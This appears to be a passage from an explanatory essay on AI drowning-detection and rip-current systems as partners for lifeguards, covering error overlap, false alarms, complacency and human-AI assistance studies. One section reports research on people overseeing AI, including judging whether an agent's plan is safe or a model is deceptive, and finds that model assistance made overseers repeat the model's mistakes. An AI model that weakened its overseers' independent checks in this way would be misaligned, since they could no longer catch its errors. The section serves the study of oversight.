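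Camera systems have reportedly helped in several rescues. Eurocom, a Bulgarian news site, reported in February 2026 that Royal Life Saving, the Australian water-safety organisation, credits the technology with helping to save at least two lives, one in Perth and one in New South Wales. Swimmer's Daily carries a headline about a rescue in the Dutch province of North Brabant but gives no further details. By 2017, Poseidon's maker claimed that its system had detected and prevented 30 drownings. In ukactive's survey, 70 of the 540 lifeguards who had used a system said it had alerted them to a drowning casualty, though several may have been describing the same incident.

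None of this shows how many of those swimmers a lifeguard would have missed. ukactive makes the same point about the makers' figures, and one lifeguard in its survey wrote: "Rarely had a genuine activation that hasn't already been seen/avoided". If that is typical, many correct alarms are for drownings that the lifeguard has also noticed, and they do not reduce the joint miss rate. Makers and operators have good reason to publicise rescues, but pools have no standard way to report incidents, so nobody can compare the rescues with the drownings that an installed system failed to detect.

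In 2016, a man had a cardiac arrest in a London leisure centre pool that had no detection system. He sank and lay on the bottom for more than five minutes before someone alerted a lifeguard. Aquatics International's *Victim's Family Allows Lifesavers to Review Drowning Footage* reports that the coroner raised three possible improvements: more frequent lifeguard rotation, more than one lifeguard at the poolside, and an underwater detection system. ISO 20380 tests whether a system detects a motionless body on the bottom, so a working system would probably have raised the alarm within half a minute. A second lifeguard might also have spotted him, and the case doesn't show which would have been more likely to.

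### Where pools use these systems

Royal Life Saving says more than 100 Australian aquatic centres now use the technology, according to Eurocom. Digital Camera World's *52% of all Australian drowning deaths happen in swimming pools* gives an earlier count of 75 public pools. The Eindhoven system is in 15 Dutch pools. Hong Kong and Catalonia, mentioned earlier, began using the technology more recently. In 2019, Singapore's government planned to install systems in 11 public pools by 2020 and in another 17 later.

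Royal Life Saving presents the systems as an addition to lifeguards and, according to Eurocom, has introduced a training module. Eurocom also reports that experts warn of a false sense of security. According to Lynxight's article, the operator BlueFit expects to cut staffing by up to 20% in some locations without replacing lifeguards. This is closer to the trade that the claim describes, although fewer rostered hours do not necessarily mean one lifeguard where there used to be two.

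### Which misses overlap with the lifeguard's

The clearest difference between lifeguards and the software is that a lifeguard's hit rate falls during an hour on watch, while the software works the same way throughout. In Sharpe and Smith's experiment, novice lifeguards caught none of the last six drownings. A camera system with a hit rate of 66% would catch about four of them. The rarity of drownings also does not make the software less likely to detect one, and a fixed camera stays pointed at its part of the pool.

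ISO 20380 does not require a camera system to detect people struggling at the surface or floating face down, but a lifeguard may well notice them. A lifeguard can also see and stop a child about to jump into water too deep for them, which no camera can do. In a quiet pool, the two would complement each other well if the lifeguard caught most struggles and the system caught the still bodies that the lifeguard overlooked.

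Glare affects both lifeguards and cameras, but not always equally. In ukactive's survey, 96% of lifeguards said glare from sunlight made the job harder, and those who had used a detection system named glare and lighting as a cause of false alarms. A ceiling camera looks through the same bright surface as the lifeguard, though from another angle, while an underwater camera avoids the reflection on top of the water. On this reasoning, in a pool with large windows, the errors of underwater cameras would be more independent of the lifeguard's than those of an overhead system, even if the overhead system had a higher hit rate in general. Neal, a New Zealand court reporter, describes a drowning in Whanganui during which there was "significant glare", although it was impossible to say how far this had affected people's view. The council has since added lifeguards, and is considering an AI system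 and another lifeguard at peak times.

Crowding is the most serious weakness that lifeguards and camera systems share, though it affects them differently. A lifeguard has too many people to watch, and Royal Life Saving Australia's *Advancing Aquatic Safety* (2024) cites research in which drowning detection was delayed when each lifeguard had more than 75 people to watch. The software has the capacity to track everyone but loses swimmers who are hidden behind others. Small swimmers in a dense group are the most likely to be missed by both.

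In the 2023 simulation by Sharpe and colleagues, experienced lifeguards missed on average 21% of drownings with 16 swimmers, 54% with 32 and 76% with 48. Suppose that a camera system misses 15% with 16 swimmers and 34% in the two busier pools, which are roughly the miss rates from the child-dummy tests without and with swimmers. If the lifeguard's and the system's misses are unrelated at each level of crowding, together they would miss roughly 16% of all drownings, compared with the 31% estimated earlier for two experienced lifeguards watching the same water.

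ukactive's live tests had as few as ten swimmers, so the figure of 34% for 48 swimmers is a guess. If the system missed 50% of drownings with 32 swimmers and 70% with 48, the lifeguard and the system together would miss about 28% of drownings with 48 swimmers, and the system would lose most of its advantage over a second lifeguard. The simulation and the dummy tests also define a miss differently, so the calculation is more useful for showing what the answer depends on than for predicting a number.

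Pools could replace the guess with a measurement by adapting the manikin drills. A tester would place a manikin in a busy pool without warning and record whether the lifeguard reacted, whether the system raised an alarm, and how long each took. The lifeguard would not receive the alarm until the trial ended. After a few hundred trials at different levels of crowding, the operator would know how often both had missed the manikin. Having a second lifeguard watch the same water during these trials would show how often two lifeguards both miss it.

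## Detection on a crowded beach

Pool systems depend on fairly clear water, a visible floor and walls that keep swimmers in view, none of which the sea reliably offers. According to *Review on Computer Vision Techniques in Emergency Situation* (2017), drownings at sea are hard to monitor because the dangerous area is so large, so most researchers had worked on pools. Several beaches now have cameras, but many of these are meant to detect something other than a drowning swimmer.

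### Small heads and moving water

A swimmer's head is about 38 pixels high in an image that is 3,840 pixels wide and spans 25 metres of pool, but about five pixels high if the same image spans 200 metres of sea. *SeaDronesSee* (Varga, Kiefer and colleagues, 2021), which presents a collection of drone footage of people in open water, notes that waves and foam can hide people, and that reflections and shadows can cause both misses and false alarms. A camera on a tower looks across the water at a shallow angle, so a wave easily hides a swimmer's head. It also captures little or nothing below the surface, so it cannot be used to raise an alarm for a body on the bottom.

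Timing how long someone has been under water doesn't work well either, because the software can detect only that a head has disappeared. Suppose that 200 people are bathing and a wave hides each of them once every ten seconds, causing 1,200 disappearances a minute. If the software fails to match a returning head to its earlier track once in every 1,000 disappearances, about one swimmer a minute will seem not to have resurfaced. That would cause more than 70 false alarms an hour, whereas the draft ISO standard for pools allows 15 false alarms a day.

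A longer timer would only delay these alarms, since the old track never resumes. The designer could make the software drop lost tracks without raising an alarm, but it would then drop the tracks of swimmers who had sunk, too. The software also loses track of swimmers who drift out of the picture across the open edge of the zone.

### Watching heads and counting people

Some shore systems still look for the swimmer in trouble. Telecinco's *Cámaras con IA vigilan cuatro playas y una piscina en Cataluña* (2026) reports that Laif, the system on the Catalan beaches, looks for people who are fighting to stay afloat or lying motionless, and that its developers trained it on emergencies that people acted out in real conditions. Laif's director, Oriol Canals, told the news agency ACN that the many false positives are welcome because they show the system responding to situations that could be a drowning,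 El Periódico reports. They are weak evidence of that, because a system that raised alarms at random would produce false positives too, and Laif has not yet had a real drowning to detect.

Other systems monitor where people are. Sightbit, an Israeli company, lets lifeguards choose which alerts to receive. *Hillel's Tech Corner* in The Jerusalem Post lists children in dangerous areas, boats and rip currents among the options. Waves interfere less with this kind of monitoring, because a head that disappears for two seconds barely changes a count of the people in an area. These systems can also warn lifeguards before a swimmer starts to drown. Sightbit's chief executive, Netanel Eliav, told VentureBeat in *Sightbit deploys AI on beaches to help lifeguards spot distressed swimmers* that people caught in rip currents usually drown only after they tire.

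But most people who enter a hazardous area come out unharmed, so most of these alerts will not be about a drowning. Letting lifeguards choose the alerts could also make the two watchers' errors overlap. A lifeguard who wrongly believes there are no rip currents today may switch off the rip alert, and then both will miss a swimmer being carried out.

### The view from a drone

A drone overhead can see between the waves, but people look smaller the higher it flies. Varga and colleagues filmed more than 20 volunteers from heights of 5 to 260 metres and labelled over 54,000 video frames. *MOBDrone* (Cafarelli, Ciampi and colleagues, 2022) provides more than 125,000 drone images for finding people who have fallen overboard. Both collections serve search and rescue, where the difficulty is finding anyone in a wide stretch of water. On a crowded beach, a drone can easily find hundreds of people,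 but the software has to work out which one is in trouble.

The SeaDronesSee data are also easier than a beach in some ways. Many of the volunteers wore life jackets, whose bright colours stand out, and some of the test frames came from the same videos as the training frames. Software that does well on these data may do worse on a new stretch of coast.

Varga and colleagues took some of the collection's pictures with a camera that also records near-infrared light, which lifeguards can't see. Swimmers look bright against the water in this light, so a drone with such a camera might detect people whom a lifeguard would miss because they are nearly invisible to the eye. However, only 432 of the 5,630 still images came from that camera, and the detection test used only their ordinary colours.

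Drones already patrol many Australian beaches. *Shark Monitoring Drones to Be Used at Sydney Beaches* (Haro, 2026) describes a New South Wales programme to watch some 70 beaches all year, with AI helping to identify dangers. In December 2026, lifesavers were extending drone patrols to three more beaches north of Sydney (NBN News, *Shark drone surveillance to hover over more Hunter beaches*, 2026). These flights look mainly for sharks, so they don't show how well drones detect drownings.

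### Finding the rip current instead of the victim

A rip current is a strong, narrow flow of water away from the shore, and it can move faster than an Olympic swimmer. Rips contributed to 47% of the 66 beach drowning deaths in Australia's 2025 National Drowning Report, according to Xinhua's *Researchers in Australia develop AI tool to identify dangerous rip currents* (2026). Many rips stay in one place for long periods, so software that misses one in a single frame has many more frames in which to detect it. In Duong's *Using AI to Help Learn About and Spot Dangerous Ocean Rip Currents*, a researcher at Surf Life Saving Australia reports that 45% of Australians think they can identify a rip but only 16% can.

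*RipVIS* (Dumitriu, Tatui and colleagues, 2025) is the main data set for detecting rip currents in video. It has 184 videos from ten countries, filmed by drones, phones and fixed beach cameras, and 150 of them show rips. Thirty trained volunteers outlined the rips, and two experts checked their work. A model has to draw the same outlines on videos it has not seen. This is hard because a rip has no fixed shape and is made of the same water as its surroundings. It may appear only as a gap in the breaking waves or a plume of sand.

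Dumitriu and colleagues score models mainly by F2, which combines the hit rate with *precision*, the share of a model's reports that are correct:

F2 = 5 × precision × hit rate / (4 × precision + hit rate)

F2 gives more weight to the hit rate, because a false alarm may only annoy bathers while a missed rip can kill. The best model scored 0.78. It found 80% of the rips, and 71% of its reports were correct. Without a step that builds up confidence in places where the model keeps detecting a rip from frame to frame, it scored 0.75.

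Two later tests used larger sets of labelled images. *NTIRE 2026 Rip Current Detection and Segmentation (RipDetSeg) Challenge Report* (Dumitriu, Ralhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with 159 registrations but only nine valid entries. *RipBench* (Dumitriu, Ralhan and colleagues, 2026) expanded the collection to 304 videos, half of them without rips. The added videos show similar water under similar conditions, so a model can't score well just by recognising surf.

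| Test | What the model has to do | Best F2 |
|---|---|---|
| RipVIS, 2025 | Outline each rip | 0.78 |
| NTIRE challenge, 2026 | Outline each rip | 0.71 |
| NTIRE challenge, 2026 | Draw a box around each rip | 0.67 |
| RipBench, 2026 | Decide whether a frame shows a rip | 0.93 |
| RipBench, 2026 | Draw a box around each rip | 0.72 |
| RipBench, 2026 | Outline each rip | 0.66 |

Each test used different images, so the lower scores in 2026 do not show that the models got worse. RipBench's best outline score is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.79 on 71 test videos.

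Deciding whether a rip is present is much easier than locating it. The best RipBench classifier recognised 93.5% of the frames with a rip and wrongly flagged about 6.5% of those without one, a figure calculated from its other scores. On one overhead video of a sand plume, 14 of 20 classifiers classified every frame correctly, while six of 16 models from two detection families never located the rip correctly. Lifeguards need the location to decide where to put the flags and which swimmers to call back.

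RipBench also gives some evidence on whether people and models find the same rips hard. Models scored 0.83 when drawing boxes around rips that appeared as dark gaps in the surf, but 0.54 for rips that appeared as sand plumes. In an early check, the experts disagreed about some rips in unusually calm water, where there are few breaking waves to leave a gap. People and models may therefore both have trouble when a rip leaves no clear gap in the surf. The camera's position, by contrast, affected some models far more than it affected people. One family of models scored 0.58 to 0.68 on footage from directly overhead but 0.11 to 0.37 on footage from the water's edge, while two experts agreed about equally well from every viewpoint. Another model did best on footage from the water's edge, although that group had only five test videos.

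These benchmarks can't show whether a model would find rips that a lifeguard overlooks. The labels are based on what trained people could see in the footage, so if a model found a rip they had missed, it would count as a false alarm. Dumitriu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measurements of the water's movement to check the labels against. The data also include very little footage of flash rips, which form suddenly and don't last. An alert might help most with these, since a lifeguard who works at the same beach every day probably knows where the permanent rips are.

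The University of New South Wales (UNSW) developed RipEye with Surf Life Saving Australia to identify possible rips in photographs of beaches. It correctly detects a rip about 80% of the time, according to Duong. Selected surf clubs are due to try it in the southern summer of 2026–27, and it might eventually help them decide where to place the flags. New Zealand researchers reported around 90% accuracy in trials of a similar tool, according to NIWA's *New technology gives sea safety hopes*. Neither figure comes with a false-alarm rate or a comparison with lifeguards on the same images.

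Even a perfect rip detector would not prevent most beach drownings. If 47% of Australia's 66 beach deaths involved rips, about 35 did not. The software would miss a bather who had a heart attack in calm water, so a lifeguard would still have to watch everyone.

### What operators have installed

Dubai has linked cameras and sensors on its public beaches to software that looks for signs of distress and unusual crowding and alerts lifeguards and supervisors. In *AI lifeguard?*, Ata reports that this has shortened response times but gives no figures. The account comes from another newspaper, *Al Etihad*, and mentions no tests.

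Surf Life Saving NSW, the lifesaving organisation for the Australian state of New South Wales, describes a 14-month trial of coastal cameras at Kiama Blowhole and Little Bay, due to end in November 2026. The software looks for people washed off the rocks while fishing. When it raises an alert, an operator in a control centre checks the pictures, takes over the cameras and sends help. The organisation chose sites with rescuers nearby, since an alert is of little use if nobody can reach the victim.

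The NSW Government's *A new lens on rock fishing safety through AI camera trial* credits the project with one rescue, in which a jet ski picked up fishermen after cameras detected them falling in at Malabar. It does not say whether anyone else had raised the alarm, and neither document gives a hit rate or a false alarm count. Detecting a fall from the rocks is also very different from picking out one struggling swimmer among hundreds.

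*Israeli firm hopes AI can curb drownings* (2022) reports that Sightbit's system had been running for more than a year in the Israeli city of Ashdod. The director of the city's coast division said Ashdod deliberately put it in areas away from the lifeguard towers. The company also ran a pilot with lifeguards at Palmahim Beach. A co-founder told ISRAEL21c, in *Israel pilots AI lifeguard tech for safer beaches*, that the beach receives an average of 10,000 people a day in high season. These accounts are based on statements by the company and city officials, not on measurements.

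The Australian and Ashdod cameras mostly watch water that no lifeguard is watching, and Laif's developers also offer their system for such places. If nobody is on duty, the human miss rate is close to 100%, so the joint miss rate is the system's own, whatever the error correlation. A camera that detects a third of the drownings there could be well worth installing, but its performance there would be poor evidence that a similar camera could replace one of two lifeguards on a patrolled beach.

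### The busiest hour

Lifeguards contend with glare, noise, heat, rain, crowds and fatigue, according to The Conversation. Heat, noise and fatigue do not affect software in the same way, so a camera system could catch some swimmers that a tired lifeguard misses. But both have more people to tell apart in a crowd, and glare can hide swimmers from both. If the camera is beside the lifeguard's tower, surf also hides the same heads from both. A camera elsewhere on the beach, or overhead, would share fewer of these problems.

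Time of day matters because swimmers get into trouble more often at some hours than at others. In the analysis of ocean lifeguards' records mentioned earlier, 64% of rescues happened between one and four in the afternoon. Suppose that the same share of drownings happens then, and that a lifeguard misses 60% of these but only 20% of the others. Adding a camera system that misses 40% at any time of day would give a joint miss rate of 18%. If the system still missed 40% overall, but 57% in the afternoon and 10% at other times, the joint miss rate would be 23%. A second lifeguard with the same miss rates as the first, in place of the camera system, would give 24%.

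All these figures except the 64% are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two watchers' errors are unrelated within each part of the day. In this example, a system could lose nearly all its advantage over a second lifeguard without any change in its average hit rate. An operator who tested the system only on quiet mornings would see the 10% and might conclude that it was an excellent partner.

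Routine records can't show whether lifeguards and detection systems tend to miss the same emergencies. A beach could log which emergencies the lifeguard noticed, which the system noticed and which both did. Those that both missed would be recorded only if someone died, or not at all if other bathers made the rescue and nobody reported it. Suppose that both caught 40 emergencies in a season, the lifeguard alone caught 30 and the system alone caught 10. If their errors were unrelated, they would both have missed about 30 × 10 / 40, or seven or eight, more. If crowds and glare affected both, the true number would be higher, but nobody could tell from the log. Deaths are also too rare to make up for the missing records. In Israel's 2021 beach season, 22 people died in the Mediterranean along the whole coast.

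Staged emergencies would provide the missing cases, as manikin drills could in a pool. A strong swimmer, with a rescuer close by, could act out a struggle or float face down at random times during the day, while someone recorded the number of bathers, wave height and the sun's position. The operator would then compare the joint miss rate of the lifeguard and the system with that of two lifeguards, hour by hour.

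Floating devices that record their position by GPS could show where rip currents were carrying water out to sea. Researchers already use these drifters, though Dumitriu and colleagues describe them as costly in the RipVIS paper. Lifeguards and software could each mark the rips they detected in the same view, and the drifters would show which ones both had missed.

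## How an alarm changes the lifeguard's own watching

Installing a camera system can change Ana's own miss rate and how much her errors overlap with the system's. A lifeguard who knows that a machine is also watching may scan less carefully, and each alarm goes to someone who has heard many alarms before. The estimates so far have left this out by assuming that Ana watches the pool the same way with or without the system. The joint-miss formula makes the same assumption, because it takes both miss rates and their correlation as given.

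### Thousands of false alarms for each true one

Suppose a pool has one real emergency every two years, and its detection system catches 90% of emergencies and raises three false alarms a day. Over two years the staff will hear about 2,190 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 true ones. When an alarm sounds, the chance that someone is drowning is therefore about 1 in 2,400, or 0.04%.

If a system detects 90% of emergencies and Ana responds at once to 80% of its alarms, true or false, it prompts an immediate response in 72% of emergencies. A system that detected only 75% would save more swimmers if she responded at once to every alarm.

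The YMCA in Ann Arbor, Michigan, gets three to four alerts a day from its Lynxight system, whether or not there is an emergency, according to Concentrate's *Ann Arbor YMCA pioneers AI technology to prevent drownings*. Lynxight says in *Will AI Make Lifeguards Stop Watching the Water?* that most alerts end with a lifeguard glancing at the zone and finding all is well.

The number of real emergencies depends on what counts as one. Royal Life Saving Australia's *Royal Life Saving Champions AI Aquatic Safety Technology with Lynxight* (2024) reports 8,000 rescues by lifeguards, six deaths and an estimated 18 non-fatal drownings in a year at the country's public pools. If these occurred at 1,000 pools with 1,200 alerts a year each, there would be about 150 alerts for every rescue and 50,000 for every drowning. Lifeguards have probably already noticed many of the swimmers they rescue, so alerts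 to emergencies they had missed would be rarer than one in 150.

In the invented pool, most lifeguards would never hear a true alarm. A lifeguard who heard one alarm a day for a 90-day summer would have about a 4% chance of hearing a true one. Checking each alarm would take perhaps ten seconds. The bigger problem is that Ana would learn from experience to expect the next alarm to be false.

### Alarms that lifeguards learn to ignore

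People respond less to unreliable alarms, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In experiments in the 1990s, James Bliss and colleagues gave people a task to do while alarms of varying reliability sounded. Most participants responded at a rate that was about equal to the share of alarms that were true, a pattern called *probability matching*. If Ana did this, she would respond to one alarm in 2,400.

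The lifeguard would probably respond far more often than that, because looking takes a few seconds and ignoring a real drowning could kill someone. The alarms in those experiments were also true much more often than a pool's would be. Still, the result is a reason to expect her to respond less often as false alarms accumulate, and it makes 80% look optimistic.

Ana might also learn to dismiss particular kinds of alarm. Water Industry Research Hub's *Assistive Lifeguard Technology* (2023) lists small children and pool equipment as causes of many false alarms, especially in systems that rely only on how long something has been under water. After fifty alarms about toddlers playing near the steps, she may be slow to check the next one. Yet small children are among the swimmers that lifeguards and cameras are most likely to overlook in a crowd, so she could be dismissing the alarms she most needs.

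The complaints about false alarms in ukactive's survey are evidence of annoyance, but lifeguards can find alarms annoying and still check every one. Operators could measure how quickly lifeguards respond, since Lynxight's product records response times. Lynxight quotes the City of Newcastle, an Australian council, as saying the system helps lifeguards respond "up to six times faster", but gives neither the times nor the number of incidents.

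### Relaxing behind a quiet system

The opposite failure is *automation complacency*, in which a person watches less carefully because a machine is also watching. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied it in 1993 with a simplified flight simulator. Participants steered and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than those whose system varied in reliability. Both groups noticed failures well when monitoring the gauges was their only task.

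A lifeguard's main task is watching, which should give some protection against complacency. But lifeguards also answer questions, enforce rules and deal with minor injuries, especially when the pool is busy. Complacency would then be worst when the pool is crowded, which is also when the software is more likely to miss someone.

Experience will not teach lifeguards to keep scanning when the system is silent, either. In the invented pool, the system would miss one emergency every 20 years, so a lifeguard who stopped scanning whenever it was silent would almost never see harm result.

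If an alarm makes a lifeguard moderately less attentive, the two together could miss more drownings than two lifeguards would. Suppose that Ana catches 50% of drownings by herself, about the average for experienced lifeguards in the 2023 simulation. Suppose also that the system detects 66%, as the cameras did with the child-sized dummy and swimmers present, and that she acts on 80% of its alarms. She then responds to an alarm in 53% of drownings, and if her own misses are unrelated to the system's failures, about 24% of drownings are missed. If she scans less because of the system and catches only 30% by herself, the share missed rises to 33%, slightly more than the 31% estimated earlier for two experienced lifeguards.

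Lynxight calls complacency "a supervision design issue" that operators can manage. It tells them to keep scanning routines and breaks unchanged, and warns that teams "quietly stretch rotations" after installation. The advice is sensible, but by giving it the company concedes that the system can change how staff behave. Lynxight also argues that two or three alerts a day guard against complacency by keeping the lifeguard's smartwatch in use. It gives no measurements to support this, and frequent alerts also teach people to ignore them.

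### Setting the threshold for the pair

Designers can make alarms more believable by raising the threshold for an alert, but the machine will then miss more drownings. They usually choose the setting that gives the machine the best balance of detections and false alarms.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed that when a machine's job is to alert a person, the best threshold for the machine alone is not the best for the pair. They had in mind cockpits, automated factories and power plant control rooms. Their mathematical analysis treats the person and the machine as two watchers whose information is noisy and partly correlated, with the person checking the machine's alerts and deciding what to do. They found that the pair's performance depends heavily on how the person's way of monitoring interacts with the machine's threshold. Designers could gain a great deal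 by setting the threshold to suit the operator's workload.

The table applies this to Ana. All the figures are invented, including the share of alarms she acts on, which rises as false alarms become rarer.

| Setting | Drownings detected | False alarms | Alarms Ana acts on | Drownings caught by the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 90% | Three a day | 80% | 72% |
| Medium | 80% | One every three days | 95% | 76% |
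| Strict | 60% | One a month | 99% | 59% |

The medium setting is best here, although the sensitive one would detect more in a test of the software alone. If Ana acted on 90% of alarms at the sensitive setting, that setting would be best, at 81%. Choosing the threshold therefore requires data on how she responds to alarms, and the best setting could differ between a quiet morning and a crowded afternoon.

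Ana's own strengths also matter. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied volunteers on Stall Catchers, a website where people watch clips of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood is flowing or has stalled. The volunteers judged 150 clips, at first alone and later with recommendations from a simulated AI. Inkpen and colleagues made three versions of the AI that were equally accurate but differed in how many of their errors were missed stalls and how many were false reports.

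The volunteers were better at recognising flowing vessels than stalled ones. When the AI missed few stalls but made more false reports, they could reject many of those reports, and their accuracy improved. Novices improved but did not reach the AI's accuracy, while the most skilled volunteers could generally tell when to follow it. Results varied most among volunteers who were about as accurate as the AI, some of whom did worse than before.

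This favours a sensitive system for lifeguards if they can recognise a harmless incident at a glance, as people easily rejected false matches in the face-recognition experiment. But the volunteers looking for stalled vessels had to judge every clip, so they could not stop looking, and they saw stalls far more often than a lifeguard sees a drowning.

### Advice that is wrong

An alarm can direct a lifeguard's attention and also affect what she concludes about a swimmer. Silence from a system she trusts can affect her conclusions too. Researchers have studied this influence mostly in medicine, where software gives a verdict or a risk score and a professional makes the decision.

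Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each review ten past intensive-care cases and rate how concerned they were about each patient. Participants worked with no AI, with an AI prediction of the risk of an emergency, with AI notes highlighting relevant data, or with both. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

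The score reflects how well the ratings separated emergencies from other cases. A fall of 100% would mean that the ratings no longer separated them at all, and a larger fall would mean that participants were more worried about the wrong patients. The algorithm had trouble with cases that nurses found easy on their own, so its errors differed from theirs, as the claim about lifeguards requires. But its misleading predictions led nurses to misjudge those easy cases.

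The highlighted data could have helped participants spot a bad prediction, but it made little difference. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said its presence "swept everything else away". A flashing alarm on a poolside screen may be just as hard to ignore, which is useful when the alarm is right. The danger for a swimmer comes when the software shows nothing and the lifeguard takes this to mean that everyone is safe.

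Experience may offer some protection against a machine's errors. In *Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists’ judgments in glaucoma*, trainee eye doctors were right 66.5% of the time when a simulated AI was right and 41.5% when it was wrong. Experts also tended to do better when the AI was right, but the difference was not statistically significant. Many lifeguards are young and fairly new to the job, so the trainees may be the better comparison.

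### An experiment on overseeing AI

The largest test of whether a model's help makes people's errors more like the model's comes from research on overseeing AI. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online workers on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. The tasks included deciding whether an AI agent's plan was safe, whether a model was being deceptive, and whether a factual claim was true. The researchers chose questions that both people and models often got wrong, because combining their answers helps little if either is nearly perfect.

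Three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the human one. Without assistance, these groups were right 62.5% of the time, and Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, was right 65.3% of the time. The people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so someone who always picked the right answer when either had it would have reached 78.0%. Both were wrong on the other 22%, and unrelated errors would have made that 13%. Their errors therefore overlapped but still left considerable room for improvement.

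Shi and colleagues then tried two kinds of assistance. In one, Sonnet suggested up to three answers in random order, with short reasons but without its confidence in each. In the other, Google's Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7% with the suggested answers and 64.5% with the split questions.

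Those averages combine a large fall in accuracy on some questions with a rise on others. On questions that Sonnet had got wrong, human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% when people were given its candidate answers. On questions that Gemini had got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% when people were given the divided questions. On questions that the models had got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 and 11.5 percentage points respectively. People's answers had become more like the models' answers, so people corrected fewer of the models' mistakes. With human accuracy at 20.6% on Sonnet's mistakes, even someone who always chose correctly between a person's answer and Sonnet's would be right only about 72.4% of the time.

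Both methods raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when to treat groups of people differently. On detailed plans, human accuracy rose for safe plans but fell for unsafe ones. Missing an unsafe plan is the study's closest parallel to missing a drowning, and accuracy on those plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the candidate answers and to 84.9% with the divided questions.

Showing people alternative answers did not prompt much independent thought. In a dataset about deception, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another listed answer was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. Dividing questions into smaller ones left people little to do. In a dataset on cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller questions, and all of them in 86.5% of sessions.

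Shi and colleagues also tried *routing*, in which software chooses between the human and the model answer to each question, usually by comparing their confidence. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-model pairing, the result was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than the better of the two sources alone, even with the routing rule that did best on the test for each combination. Routing failed because confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. Given one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence would favour the right one about 73% of the time, and the level of agreement among the three people would do so about 64% of the time.

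A pool doesn't need a router to assign each case to the lifeguard or the software, because either can raise the alarm. The software's effect on the lifeguard's own watching matters more at a pool, since a lifeguard who has learned to see the water as the software does would catch fewer of the drownings that the software misses.

The comparison between assisted and unassisted people is observational. Shi and colleagues recruited for each condition separately and have no record of assigning people at random, so some of the difference could come from who took part. They also tested each method with only one model, so they can't separate the method's effect from the model's. On two of the datasets, the benchmarked models could search the web but the assistants could not, which may have made the assistance worse. The participants were not trained overseers. Still, with both methods, people's performance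 fell by a large amount on the cases the models got wrong, and misleading predictions had a similar effect in the nursing experiment.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also go wrong by treating a model's answer as independent of what they already know, as the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues did. Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically when the neglect makes a person worse off with an AI than without one.

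In their theory, the effect of an AI is the value of the information it adds, minus a penalty for using it badly. Both depend on *information overlap*, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. When overlap is low, even people who ignore the overlap gain from the AI. When it is intermediate, a weak AI makes them worse, and only a good enough one helps. When overlap is high, it is best to use either the person alone or the AI alone. For a pool, using the AI alone would mean that the lifeguard stopped scanning and only responded to alarms.

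Suppose Ana is uneasy about a dense group of children and puts the chance that one of them is in trouble at 1 in 10. The detection system raises no alarm. If she believes it detects 90% of drownings wherever they happen, she should lower her estimate to about 1 in 90 and look elsewhere. But if the crowd also hides the children from the camera, and the system detects only 20% of drownings in such groups, the correct estimate is about 1 in 12. By treating the system's silence as an independent check when the crowd obstructs both her view and the camera's, she looks away with almost as much reason to worry as before.

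Amin and colleagues also argue that overlap stays roughly constant as an AI improves, provided it draws on the same information. If so, a swimming pool would reduce the overlap more by adding underwater cameras than by upgrading the software behind its overhead ones.

Their framework also includes a case in which an AI is far more useful to a person than it would be alone. If a disease is very rare, neither a doctor nor an AI may be confident enough to justify treatment, but their separate evidence may be enough when combined. Drownings are rare too, but a lifeguard needs much less certainty to check on a swimmer than a doctor needs to begin treatment, so the gain at a pool would probably be smaller. This is all theory, which Amin and colleagues did not test on people.

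### Cancer diagnosis with fewer shared errors

Assistance does not always make people's errors more alike. *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments in which medical novices diagnosed lung cancer from CT scans of real patients. The first experiment randomly varied whether participants had an AI's input while training, while diagnosing, in both phases or in neither. Accuracy was 68% with no AI, 71% with AI only in training, 75% with AI only while diagnosing, and 81% with AI in both phases.

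He and colleagues measured overlap as the share of other participants in the same group who had made the same errors as a given person. This index was about 47 without AI, 26 with AI while diagnosing and 21 with AI in both training and diagnosis. Unrelated errors would give an index close to the group's error rate. That rate was 32% without AI and 25% with AI while diagnosing, so nearly all the excess overlap had disappeared. They also simulated committees in which a third person settled disagreements between two others. Committees with AI while diagnosing came closer to the accuracy that independent errors would give. Those with AI only in training moved slightly further from it, even though their members had become more accurate.

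The result is about errors that people share with one another, while the errors of a lifeguard working with an alert need to differ from the machine's. It does suggest that people using the same AI don't necessarily adopt its answers. When the AI was wrong, participants who had used it while diagnosing still disagreed with it about two thirds of the time. The AI gave a probability, along with six features of the scan to explain it. He and colleagues suggest that having to study these kept people thinking, although their experiments can't confirm this.

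Participants who had AI only while diagnosing missed more cancers than the group without it, and their hit rate fell by nine percentage points. Their accuracy still rose because they raised fewer false alarms. Only the group with AI in both phases seemed to improve on both counts, and the evidence for its higher hit rate was weak. A manager who judged a new alert system by overall accuracy could overlook an increase in missed drownings.

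In the second experiment, one group used the AI for the first 15 of 30 cases and then worked alone. On the remaining cases, they were ten points more accurate than people who had never used the AI, missed fewer cancers and shared fewer errors. Lifeguards might learn similarly by reviewing recordings of the system's alerts, including false ones, after a shift, when no swimmer depends on their attention.

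### Keeping the lifeguard's judgement separate

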